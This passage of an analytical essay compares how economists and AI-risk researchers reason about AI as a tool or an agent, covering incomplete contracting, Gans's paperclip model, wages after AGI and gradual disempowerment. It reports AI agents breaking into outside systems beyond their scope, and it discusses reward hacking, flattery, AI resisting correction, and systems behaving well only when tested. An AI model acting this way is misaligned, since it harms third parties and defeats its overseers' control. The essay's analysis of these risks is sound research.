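The demand for data is reasonable too, but economists did not apply it evenly. In *Harms of AI*, published in the same year as the column, Acemoglu admitted there was no conclusive evidence that the harms he described were "imminent or substantial". He wanted to study them anyway, before they became difficult or impossible to reverse, and risk researchers could have defended their work in the same way.

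The column's evidence of present harm was also weaker than it looked. Acemoglu wrote that firms that increased their use of AI by 1 percent cut hiring by about 1 percent. In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quoted the study behind this figure, which Acemoglu had co-written. The study found less hiring for non-AI positions at individual workplaces, but no discernible link between exposure to AI and employment or wages across whole occupations or industries.

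### A distraction from present harm

Acemoglu set superintelligence aside mainly because AI was already doing damage. Alexander thought this had no bearing on what AI might do later. He compared it to arguing that nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100 because climate change is already causing hurricanes and wildfires. He also wrote that the column contained no argument against future danger. That slightly overstates it, since Acemoglu did say that recent progress was confined to narrow tasks and involved nothing close to true reasoning. But this was again the argument that superintelligence is far off, and Acemoglu gave it only a few sentences.

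Critics of the AI companies made the same complaint after ChatGPT came out. In 2023, according to Slashdot's *Is Concern About Deadly AI Overblown?*, four researchers called it dangerous to be distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" and wanted attention to go to the companies' exploitative practices. Smith also dismissed the risk, but he disagreed with them about the distraction. He thought exaggerated risks usually do divert attention, but that too few people believed in this one for it to matter.

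The complaint is about how to divide people's attention. If it is true, it gives a reason to talk less about loss of control, but it does not make loss of control less likely. It also assumes that the two concerns compete, and only evidence about money and attention can settle whether they do. Alexander thought they could share research. Methods for finding out how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions, for example, might later reveal whether a more capable system is hiding its goals.

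### A convenience for the companies

The suspicion that talk of extinction benefits AI companies is the newest ground for dismissal, and none of the seven dismissals depends on it. In 2016, ITIF feared instead that such talk would lead governments to hold the industry back. Some people were already suspicious of motives, however. According to Aguilar's summary, *Frankenstein's paperclips* mentions people who thought Musk's real concern was a monopoly by Facebook and Google.

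The suspicion became more plausible in 2023, when the heads of AI companies signed the statement on extinction risk. Critics said the warning could help these companies by making their products sound impressive and by encouraging strict rules, which would be harder on small competitors. Either is a good reason to check what a company says about its own models. But a company's interest in a claim does not make the claim false, and this one is older than the companies that stand to gain from it. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and MIRI was founded in 2000. Smith also noted in 2023 that the people most afraid of AI had been worrying about it for many years.

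### Ideology and share prices in 2026

By 2026 some economists had shifted from criticizing the fear of superhuman machines to criticizing the ambition to build them. In February the Hamilton Project, a policy program at the Brookings Institution, published *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* by the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026). They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do, as would an assistant that helps a trained aircraft mechanic decide which tests to run. They believe companies invest too little in such tools, partly because of poor incentives and partly because the AI field is "gripped by an ideological vision" that treats AGI as its highest goal.

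News coverage added science fiction to the discussion. Axios' *Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI* reported Acemoglu's view that the field's "replacing humans agenda" gets a lot of support from science fiction. The paper's passage on ideology is about what AI developers are trying to build, not whether people could lose control of it.

Acemoglu and colleagues define AGI as machines that exceed all human capabilities, which is closer to what risk researchers call superintelligence. They are "skeptical that AGI is anywhere close to imminent". How far off it is still matters to their case, because a company that expects AGI within a few years has little reason to build tools for workers. They concede that ideology does not determine what is technically possible, so calling AGI an ideological goal may help explain why so many people pursue it, but cannot show that they will fail.

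An AI risk researcher would agree with parts of the paper. Acemoglu and colleagues think AI is less trustworthy than ordinary software when it acts alone, because it does not follow fixed rules. They cite a case in which customers talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away PlayStations and stocking live fish. They conclude that AI usually works best alongside a human expert. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also want AI companies to abandon the goal of superhuman machines, but because they expect such machines to kill everyone, as they argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

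In September 2026, current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic said publicly that they believed AI could wipe out humanity. Duncan Weldon discussed this in Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), part of a weekly markets column from the Clark Center, a research center at the University of Chicago's business school that regularly polls economists. He wrote that AI risk seemed to have "gone mainstream", and that cynics could see why AI companies might want to stress the power of their technology before selling shares to the public. He gave no reason to think extinction unlikely, but moved on to other risks from AI "whether one takes this scenario seriously or not". The main one was that investors had overvalued AI companies and that a fall in their value could hurt the whole economy. He cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that American investment in AI would rise from 1.8 percent of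 GDP in 2026 to 2.8 percent in 2028.

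## Whether AI is a tool with an owner or an agent with aims

Economists and AI risk researchers could agree on when powerful AI will arrive and still disagree about whether to fear it, because they describe it differently. In most economic models, AI is capital. It has a price and an owner, and it does whatever task the owner gives it. In arguments about loss of control, AI is an agent that chooses its actions according to some aim.

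### Two descriptions of one machine

An economist usually starts with a production function, which gives the output Y that a firm gets from capital K and labor L:

Y = F(K, L)

AI is part of K. The firm decides how much capital and labor to use by making its profit as large as possible, where r is the cost of a unit of capital, w is the wage and each unit of output sells for 1:

profit = F(K, L) − rK − wL

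The firm makes every choice in these equations. The task model adds detail about who does which job, but the firm still decides.

An AI risk researcher starts with a choice that the machine makes:

chosen action = the available action a with the highest expected R(a)

R is the machine's own measure of success. The owner cares instead about U(a), how good action a is for the owner. The owner's interests affect what happens only to the extent that R resembles U or the owner can limit which actions are available.

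Correct calculations based on the two descriptions can give different answers about how an improvement in the machine affects its owner. Suppose a system maintains the equipment in a factory. Doing the repairs earns it a score of 80 and is worth 80 to the owner. A better version also finds a way to edit the maintenance log, which earns a score of 100 and is worth nothing to the owner. If the system is a tool, the owner chooses between the two options, ignores the new one and still gets 80. If it is an agent, the system chooses the option with the higher score, and the owner gets nothing.

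| Question | AI as a tool | AI as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what the machine does? | The owner | The machine, within limits that people can enforce |
| Can a more capable machine hurt its own owner? | No, because the owner can ignore the new abilities | Yes, if R and U differ |
| Who else can lose? | Workers, competitors, victims of misuse | Possibly everyone |
| What should people work on? | Wages, ownership, taxes | The machine's aims, and ways to correct or stop it |

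The tool description can still lead to alarming conclusions. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, began with the people who could work from home during the pandemic. They receive text and data over the internet, apply what they know, and send text and data back. AI can learn to do this from enough examples of experts doing it. Myerson, a Nobel laureate in economics, feared that a small number of people would then direct very large organizations through machines that follow their orders, and that this concentration of power would weaken political institutions.

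Economists had seen AI described as an agent. Aghion and colleagues quoted a definition of AI as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", but they left the goals out of their model and treated AI as the latest stage of 200 years of automation, which began with machines such as the spinning jenny. *Democratic control of the means of prediction* (Kasy 2022) came closer to the agent description. Acemoglu had treated AI as a production technology, while Kasy, also an economist, proposed treating it as automated decision-making that optimizes a reward. But Kasy then asked who defines the reward, which leaves open whether the machine will do what those people meant.

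Some computer scientists defend the description of AI as a tool. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as "a separate species". That is a claim about AI, and it could be wrong. Economists, by contrast, leave a machine's aims out of a production function because a study of wages can usually do without them, so the omission isn't evidence that the machine has none.

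### Contracts with gaps

Economists have a theory of agents whose aims differ from those of the people they work for. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Gillian Hadfield, who taught law and economics at the University of Southern California, applied it to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018).

A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. It would align the agent with the principal perfectly, but people can almost never write one. An order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. A reward function, the rule that scores an AI's behavior during training, has gaps for similar reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race.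 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield considered such gaps "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Designers should therefore expect an incomplete contract and look for the best one they can write.

One result they borrowed concerns jobs in which the employer can measure only part of the work. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued that it may be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than a bonus for test scores, because the bonus draws effort away from whatever the test doesn't measure. Suppose a teacher splits ten hours a week between test practice and creative problem-solving, and the benefit to pupils is the product of the two amounts of time. An even split produces a benefit of 25. If a bonus leads the teacher to move four more hours into test practice, the benefit falls to 9, even though test scores go up. By the same reasoning, the designer of a self-driving car might reward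 speed less strongly than they could, because courtesy to other drivers is hard to score.

The paper's main proposal came from law. Suppose a contract pays a mover for each box carried across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the mover walks around it because of courts, reputation and a sense of guilt. A robot with the same contract knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that any robust solution would need to give machines access to these outside norms. They did not want designers to program in a fixed list of norms, since the vase matters little if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients.

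They also distinguished two degrees of conflict. A "weakly strategic" AI pursues its own reward even where this reduces value for people, as the boat did. A "strongly strategic" AI might rewrite its reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people to prevent a change. Contract theory offers less help with the strongly strategic kind. People might have to compensate such a system for giving up its old reward, as a firm pays a supplier to change a contract. Or they might treat its willingness to ask for human input as a sign of good aims, although a clever system could ask only when the answer made little difference. The most useful idea here is the distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's decision carried out. People who lost control of an AI could still have full formal authority over it but no real authority.

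Robin Hanson objected in 2019 that economists' theory of agency does not predict catastrophe from clever agents. In an ordinary case, a contractor knows that a job costs $60,000, but the owner knows only that such jobs cost up to $100,000 and pays $40,000 too much. The owner still gets the building. A cleverer contractor might keep more of the surplus, but that falls far short of catastrophe. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined in 2020 what this literature can show about AI. It shows that a difference in aims is not enough to cause disaster. But it assumes that contracts are enforceable, usually because a court or other institution stands behind them. Because the theory assumes that the agent can't overpower the court, it can't be used to estimate how likely an agent is to do so.

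### A paperclip machine with a control problem

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto tried to model an agent that can take things by force. He used a "jungle" economy, where the strong take whatever they want from the weak and nobody trades unless they have to. The AI's only goal is to make paperclips. It starts with no power, but it can spend resources to gain some.

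The danger from an AI depends on the resources it needs to overpower people, as well as on its aims. It takes everything if overpowering each additional person gains it more resources than it uses. Suppose each person owns 10 units. If overpowering one more person always uses 4 units, the AI continues until nobody has anything left. If it uses 1 unit for the weakest person, 2 for the next and so on, the AI stops at about the tenth person.

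Gans then assumed that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in it. This gives the paperclip machine the same problem as its human makers. The specialist would be stronger and have a different goal, and would use all the resources to accumulate more power. That would leave no paperclips, so the paperclip machine keeps the specialist switched off. It would still switch on AIs that do research, because they can't seize anything. It therefore stays weak and has to get its resources through voluntary trade, so its existence cannot make people worse off.

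It is an elegant result that applies Bostrom's argument to the machine itself. But it assumes that a more powerful AI is a different AI with different goals. Gans said the danger would return if a system could grow stronger and keep its original aim, and the paper could not establish whether one could. A present-day system can already run as many copies with identical software. If the copies share its aim, it can gain power by obtaining more computers, without creating a rival. The model also starts with only one machine. People face a control problem too, but they keep building stronger systems because their competitors do, and a paperclip machine with competitors might do the same.

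*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers a different economic answer to the paperclip case. As production continues, further paperclips become worth less to the machine, and stopping them becomes worth more to everyone else. A market mechanism that compares these values would halt production once stopping is worth more, for example when another million paperclips are worth 5 to the machine and stopping is worth 8 to everyone else. This could work well for machines that accept the result, but Bostrom's machine has a reason to reject it.

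In a newsletter post written after a conference on transformative AI, Gans made a simpler argument. People keep developing AI because it is very valuable to them, so they have no reason to threaten its existence, and a superintelligence would have no reason to kill them in self-defense. But people value the service, and they readily replace one version of a system with a better one. Replacement would threaten a system that had a lasting aim. The argument also leaves out Bostrom's other motive for conflict, that people hold resources the machine could use.

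### Neither labor nor capital

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that an economics education makes people worse at thinking about AGI. He blamed in particular the words "labor" and "capital", which on the surface separate people from everything else but also come with habits of thought. In his account, economists know that an injection-molding machine will never start a company or seize power, so once they classify AGI as capital, they stop asking about its motives. But the AGI Byrnes has in mind could found and run companies, learn new skills and operate unfamiliar robots after a little practice. In these respects it resembles labor, although factories can make more of it.

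Byrnes thought ordinary reasoning about prices would fail if AGI behaved like both workers and manufactured goods. A growing population doesn't run out of useful work, because people keep finding new things to do. Manufactured goods usually become cheaper as firms make more of them. If both patterns held for AGI, increasing its supply would lead to more uses, more use would make it cheaper, and its market would never reach equilibrium.

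Several economists replied in the comments. One professor agreed that colleagues assume, usually without saying so, that AI will always be a tool, and proposed dividing production into physical work and information processing instead of capital and labor. Another economist was harsher about the profession than Byrnes had been. Other readers defended it. One pointed out that supply can equal demand at every moment in a rapidly growing market, and that shortages of chips or electricity could raise costs. Another thought economists were simply skeptical about superintelligence arriving soon, like most academics, and that more and more of them were working on transformative AI.

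Byrnes answered that he was criticizing economists who never consider AGI, not those who consider it and judge it distant. It is plausible that some economists never consider it, but the comments can't show that economics courses are the cause. Korinek and Growiec took the same kind of courses and went on to write about machines that nobody owns or controls.

In the most helpful reply, one reader argued that if AIs spend their income as their owners wish, it is the owners' income, and ordinary economics applies. Anyone who wants to treat AIs as economic actors in their own right has to show that they would spend independently. Byrnes thought this was a bookkeeping question, and that what mattered was whether the machines would end up making cancer cures or paperclips. But the two questions are closely related, because an AI that spends a company's money on paperclips against the owner's wishes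 is an agent, however the company's accounts classify it.

### Acemoglu, Gans and the break-in at Hugging Face

Incidents in 2026 made the argument less hypothetical. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while pursuing goals OpenAI had given them. Anthropic's agents also hacked outside systems. Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, quotes the reasoning log of one OpenAI agent. The agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anthropic attributed its own cases partly to "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task".

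Acemoglu now called preventing rogue superintelligence the more urgent challenge, after telling readers in 2021 to stop worrying about it. But he saw no compelling evidence that models would escape control "if they are better trained and monitored". He thought the incidents showed "distorted intelligence". Companies train their models to score well on imperfect measures, such as user approval and the share of simple tasks completed, and the models learn to cheat and flatter. Each new round of training changes the whole model, so Acemoglu suspected that adding a skill for legal work could damage its behavior elsewhere, though the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure. In *Forvrengt intelligens på KI-fronten* (2026), the Norwegian version of the article in Agenda Magasin, he compared the models to a car with faulty steering and brakes, and rejected the idea of a supercar with a will of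 its own. He proposed using simpler measures that are harder to game and confining models to well-defined domains.

In early October, Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter, first asking whether the problem was superintelligence or distorted intelligence. He objected to equating goal-driven, autonomous behavior with intelligence, since plants and insects have goals too. *How AI Fails Us*, an earlier paper by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, makes a related point, criticizing the AI field for seeing intelligence as "autonomous rather than social and relational". Gans (2026) replied in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* that a machine can be "super AND distorted". He argued that a machine that pursues a poorly specified measure in ways its makers did not authorize is Bostrom's paperclip machine.

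Gans was right about this. Acemoglu had arrived at the alignment problem through bad incentives, much as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did eight years earlier with the example of the teacher's bonus. Acemoglu's insect example doesn't help his case either, because the argument for loss of control depends on a machine having goals and being good at reaching them, whether or not we call that intelligence.

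Gans also insisted that a person always chooses the objective, so AI has no free mind of its own and reflects the preferences of people in the labs. People do choose the training objective, but choosing what to reward is different from choosing what the machine will do to get the reward. Somebody at OpenAI chose points as the reward in the boat race, and the boat still didn't finish.

Gans and Acemoglu disagreed most about the remedy. Gans thought that confining AI to safe domains would stop experiments, limit discovery to a few people, and have prevented most of AI's current uses. He preferred to deal with harms after they occur, and was optimistic because people already cope with one another's distortions. That is a good argument about agents roughly as strong as we are. Courts and employers can manage a dishonest person because they are stronger than any one person. But in his own paperclip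 paper, Gans had listed three conditions for a control problem: the machine is stronger than its owner, has different interests, and seeks the owner's resources. If all three hold, nobody may be able to manage the harm afterwards. Acemoglu's confinement makes more sense in that case, provided that it holds against a system able to break into other companies' computers.

### What would settle it

The incidents count against describing AI purely as a tool, since a tool does not recognize that an action is off limits and take it because other tools are doing so. The incidents also complicate the vase example. The agent in the log understood the unwritten term of its contract but broke it anyway. Knowing human norms was not enough without a reason to follow them, and the only norm that seems to have influenced the agent was what its peers were doing.

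But the incidents are weaker evidence for the full agent description. These agents were trying to get results on tasks that people had given them, which makes them weakly strategic in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's sense. They caused harm without any grudge against Hugging Face or anyone else. The security expert Bruce Schneier describes this kind of case in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), where he calls AIs hacking on their own, "not even maliciously", potentially the most destabilizing form of AI hacking. A strongly strategic system would protect its own aims from correction across many tasks, even when doing so doesn't help with the task at hand.

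Acemoglu's account and Bostrom's also make different predictions. Acemoglu expects a "brittle house of cards" that malfunctions more as people demand more of it. If he is right, unauthorized behavior should often interfere with the task, and even very capable models should mostly stop it when trained on better measures in a single domain. If Bostrom is right, unauthorized behavior should serve the machine's aim more effectively as capability rises, and better measures should remove the crude cases first. A laboratory could test part of this by training equally capable models both ways and giving them chances to exceed their instructions. Bad behavior in the models confined to a single domain would be strong evidence against Acemoglu's account. Good behavior would be harder to interpret, because a strongly strategic system would also behave well if it could tell it was being tested.

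## Whether comparative advantage protects people from more capable machines

Even an economist who expects machines to outdo people at every task can argue from comparative advantage that people will keep working. David Ricardo used comparative advantage in 1817 to explain why two countries gain from trade even if one of them produces everything with less labor. Smith (2024) applied it to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a year after arguing that chatbots could not destroy humanity. Unlike Autor's and Bessen's arguments, Smith's doesn't depend on there being some necessary task that machines can't do.

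### Why a better machine may leave work to people

A lawyer with limited time may hire a typist, even one who types more slowly than the lawyer does. Smith thought AI would face a similar limit in computing power, or compute, because compute used for one task cannot be used for another at the same time, however much the world builds. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* gives an example in which an AI doctor provides an appointment worth $1,000 and a human doctor provides one worth $200, but the same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. The human doctor sees the patient because using the compute for the appointment would produce $1,000 less value than using it for engineering.

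Suppose an hour of compute produces either 100 units of research or 50 units of care, and an hour of human work produces either 1 unit of research or 2 units of care. The machine is 100 times better at research and 25 times better at care, but it gives up two units of research for each unit of care, while a person gives up only half a unit. If 25 people each move an hour from research to care, they provide 50 units of care and give up 25 units of research. An hour of compute can then move from care to research, where it produces 100 units. Society has the same amount of care and 75 more units of research, so people do the care.

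Suppose compute rents for $100 an hour and care from a machine costs $2 a unit. As long as customers want more care than people can supply, a person who provides two units an hour earns $4 an hour. If the rent falls to $1, machine care costs 2 cents a unit and the person's wage falls to 4 cents an hour. The theorem still holds, since people still have work and still do the work in which they give up least. But it doesn't guarantee that their wages will cover food and shelter, which the table assumes cost $20 a day.

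| Rent of compute, per hour | Price of care, per unit | Human wage, per hour | Pay for eight hours | Care that an hour's wage buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $2 | $4 | $32 | 2 units |
| $62.50 | $1.25 | $2.50 | $20 | 2 units |
| $1 | 2 cents | 4 cents | 32 cents | 2 units |

An hour's wage always buys two units of care or four units of research, four times as much research as the worker could do alone. When compute is cheap, people can therefore still buy as much of what machines produce, but they can buy less food, housing and energy unless these become cheaper too.

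Readers told Smith that he had underestimated how cheap compute would get. He answered that a society with more AI is richer and spends more on it, so the value of AI's best use keeps rising "without limit". More demand would probably support the price of compute, but the price rises only if supply grows more slowly than demand, and comparative advantage does not guarantee that.

Trade also has to save more machine time than it uses. In the example, an hour of human work replaces only 2.4 minutes of compute. If instructing a person and checking the result takes more machine time than that, it is cheaper to let the machine provide the care, whatever the rent is. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a common comparison in which people are to AGI as ants are to people. People almost never trade with ants, partly because they can't explain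 a job to them. Some still conclude that AGI would trade with us, because even a far superior machine would have more valuable uses for its time than some tasks.

*Will AI take all the jobs?* (2024) quotes a political objection from the blogger Kevin Drum, who thought voters would never accept "lives of drudgery" just so compute could go to a slightly more profitable use. If he is right, people would get the AI doctor but would need some other source of income.

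### Horses, energy and the price of food

Smith considered horses the most frightening counterexample. They kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, and their numbers collapsed anyway. Horses took up city land and their owners' time, which were worth more in other uses once motor vehicles appeared. Data centers need energy, which people need to live, as well as compute, which they don't. If more energy were all it took to make more AI, AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until most people could not afford fuel or food. An acre that earns $500 a year growing wheat and $5,000 powering a data center will go to the data center unless a law prevents it. Korinek and Stiglitz had described such competition for resources in 2017. Smith cited India in the late 1800s as a precedent, where growing cash crops is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions.

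One of his two replies was that energy does not limit compute today. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so the bottleneck seems to be chip factories, which people don't need in order to eat. That is true of the present chip industry, but machines that could build factories cheaply would remove the bottleneck.

He also replied that governments would restrict the resources AI may use, or tax its owners, before they let people starve. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he put this point first. He now presented the essay as a case for some limit on data centers, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted.

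Limits of this kind could work, and they answer the horse example better than anything else in the essay. But they change the argument, because a living wage would then depend on a law as well as on comparative advantage, and the law would need a government that ordinary people can still influence. Smith wrote little about how this could fail. He thought it unlikely that a few AI owners with robot armies would overthrow governments, and called that "a dark sci-fi world". He also warned that AI might successfully demand ownership of its own means of production, and then its profits would no longer go to people.

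### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), who had developed the task model with Acemoglu, asks what would happen in the long run if compute could do every kind of work. The paper divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, so output cannot keep rising unless the economy does more of it or its price climbs without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, advancing science and defending the country. The economy can keep growing without doing more supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts, judging court cases and, Restrepo suggests, academic economics.

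In the model, comparative advantage does not lead to a permanent division of labor in which machines do the research and people do the care, because compute keeps growing and the number of people does not. Under that division, research would pile up while the amount of care stayed the same. If care is a bottleneck, its price would rise until it was worth using compute there as well. Machines therefore end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them.

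From then on, a worker is worth the compute that the worker saves:

wage = price of compute × compute needed to replace the worker

In the care example, an hour of work replaces 0.04 hours of compute, which is worth $4 at $100 an hour. The price of compute, measured in goods, falls as compute becomes plentiful but settles above zero. Wages therefore don't disappear, but they stop growing with the economy. In a version of the model where machines also do science, wages keep growing because new knowledge makes compute more productive. If compute grows by 10 percent a year and knowledge by 5 percent, output grows by 15 percent, and the formula implies that wages grow by 5 percent.

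Supplementary work pays even less than the formula allows. People keep these jobs because so many workers already do them that pay is too low to make automation worthwhile. Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated, though Restrepo called it only an "intriguing possibility". This job security would depend on low pay, because a large raise would make the work worth automating.

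Restrepo expects labor's share of income to fall toward zero. How fast this might happen can be roughly calculated from estimates he cites, that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations per second and all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. By the low estimate, eight billion brains have 8,000 times the capacity of those computers. If compute doubled every year, computers would match the brains in 13 years, and ten years later people would account for about 0.1 percent of total computing capacity. By the high estimate, this would take only ten years longer. The calculation assumes that AGI exists and that replacing a person takes as much compute as a brain uses.

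Workers can receive a smaller share of a much larger economy and still earn more. Restrepo proved that, within the model, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Otherwise some of them could move to a "no-AGI zone" and produce things the old way, and an efficient economy would already have made that arrangement. The proof fails if the zone needs another scarce resource. Farmers there, for example, would have to outbid data centers for land. Restrepo acknowledged this but expected AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He added that people own land just as they own their labor, though this is less reassuring for those who own no land.

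Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, also point out that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, so the proof does not show that workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

| Restrepo's result | What it assumes | If the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over all bottleneck work | Compute can do every kind of work at a finite cost, and grows without limit | An essential task that only people can do keeps their labor scarce and valuable |
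| Wages cannot exceed the cost of replacing people | Competitive markets, and enough compute can make up for a missing "human touch" | People can charge more where customers insist on a person, as in sports |
| The labor share tends to zero | Capped wages, and compute that grows without limit | The share settles above zero if compute stops growing |
| Workers as a group earn no less than before AGI | Doubling compute and labor doubles output, and nothing else is scarce | Owners of land or energy may take the gains |

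Thompson and colleagues were unsure that compute would keep growing. They noted that processors' performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8 percent a year in 2008–2013. They also questioned whether markets would stay competitive, because the owners of AI might turn their wealth into "overwhelming political power" and workers might then be paid less than their work is worth.

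### From lost income to lost control

Sharing the wealth would be arithmetically easy. Imagine 1,000 people, ten of whom own all the compute. Compute earns 99 percent of income, and all 1,000 share the remaining 1 percent equally as wages. A 10 percent tax on income from compute, divided equally among everyone, would raise the other 990 people's incomes about elevenfold. But more than nine-tenths of their income would then come from a government that could stop paying it, rather than from employers who need their work.

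*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that losing this kind of leverage could end in humanity losing control of its future, without the sudden takeover that Bostrom described. In this account, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labor and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. As AI replaces human work, that need disappears and deliberate control weakens too.

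Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which companies stop needing workers and then human managers. They warn that people might eventually be unable to secure enough land and energy for their basic needs. Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the income workers lose goes to the owners of capital, who are also people, and that governments could tax AIs if they earned wages of their own. He expects great inequality, but he doesn't expect humanity as a whole to lose its wealth.

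That is right as long as a state keeps enforcing property rights. Wages are also a kind of insurance. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but that would help little if an hour's work paid 4 cents.

The state is therefore the most important part of the argument. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens, and many are less accountable to them. *Position*, a 2026 paper on taxing AI use, expects the same of governments that tax AI capital instead of wages, and urges governments to pass such a tax before they lose the incentive. It overstates the comparison by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say, so a population can be comfortable and still lack power. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) offers Norway as a counterexample, a democracy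 that saves its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its people. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive the change. But the comparison with oil states may understate the danger, because even an oil state needs people as soldiers, police and officials, and a government with sufficiently capable machines might not.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment will be political. This argument relies on people still having the vote, and a vote changes something only if officials and soldiers carry out the result. If AI systems drafted the laws, advised the ministers and ran the police, citizens could keep what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield called formal authority after losing real authority. Davidson replies that handing decisions to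 AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, since people are often selfish and incompetent. But he doesn't say whom the government's AI would be aligned with, and a system that faithfully serves a ministry may not serve the voters.

The third area is culture, where AI would produce more and more of what people read and watch, and could persuade them that giving up decisions is harmless. Davidson expects people to keep control as consumers, because they have the money and will copy those who visibly flourish. This is the weakest of his objections, because what people read and watch also shapes what they want.

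Kulveit and colleagues think these losses would reinforce one another. Wealth buys influence over the law, the law protects the wealth, and a changed culture accepts both. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their account includes only feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička argues that societies notice what is happening to them and fight over it, and expects serious conflict well before the decline is complete. Expecting conflict can be enough to start it, just as customers who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Sanders's proposed cap on data centers is an early example of such resistance. The objection is a reason to think a quiet, steady decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that the resistance would win. People have more to bargain with while employers and governments still need them.

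Davidson's best objection is to the last step, from most people losing power to everyone losing it. The heads of governments and leading AI companies would still be in charge, and if their AI advisers were truthful, they would see the danger coming. He guessed that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Because the process is gradual, he thought people could study it and respond as it unfolded.

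Davidson then built the strongest scenario he could against his own view. In it, about 20 AI companies and several rival blocs compete. Their AIs do not seek power, but they are slightly misaligned and spend some resources on aims that nobody values. People who give their AIs more freedom get ahead of people who don't, and adopt beliefs that justify doing so, while humanity's total share shrinks. The scenario is coherent, but it requires the misalignment to last for years while millions of very capable AIs could be working to fix it. Gradual disempowerment is therefore more convincing as a way for a few people to end up in control than as a way for all humans to lose it, though the majority would lose control in either case.

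This argument links the falling labor share that economists study to the loss of control that risk researchers fear, and it works even if no machine ever disobeys its owner. It also weakens each group's reason for setting aside the other's subject. Economists who rely on taxes and transfers assume that governments will keep answering to people whose work they don't need. Bostrom and Open Philanthropy gave unemployment lower priority because they expected society to have time to correct its mistakes, but people who lose their jobs may also lose the power to correct those mistakes.

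Wages might keep rising even as the economy stops depending on workers. *Resolving the automation paradox* finds that wages can rise in a competitive economy while labor's share of income falls. In Restrepo's model, total pay rises throughout the transition if a shortage of compute slows it. Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working. After AGI, he writes, "we would not be missed", and a strike would achieve very little.

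## What counts as evidence about an event without precedent

Nobody has observed an economy that could do without workers, or a machine that people could not switch off, so economists and AI risk researchers also disagreed about what could count as evidence for either. Economists trusted long data series, studies that isolate a cause, and published models, while risk researchers argued from the likely behavior of systems that did not exist yet.

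Economists had good reasons for their caution. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and two coauthors found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Two other economists found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not clearly linked to which firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. A plausible story about AI replacing junior staff would have fitted both countries equally well. A published model allows a similar check, because a critic can change one assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds.

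Labor economists' methods are weakest when the economy itself changes. *Position*, a November 2026 paper that treats predicting AI's effect on labor as a machine learning problem, describes economics as suited to isolating causes within the institutions and labor market that economists observe. A study of a thousand firms that use chatbots can't show what would happen if firms stopped needing staff.

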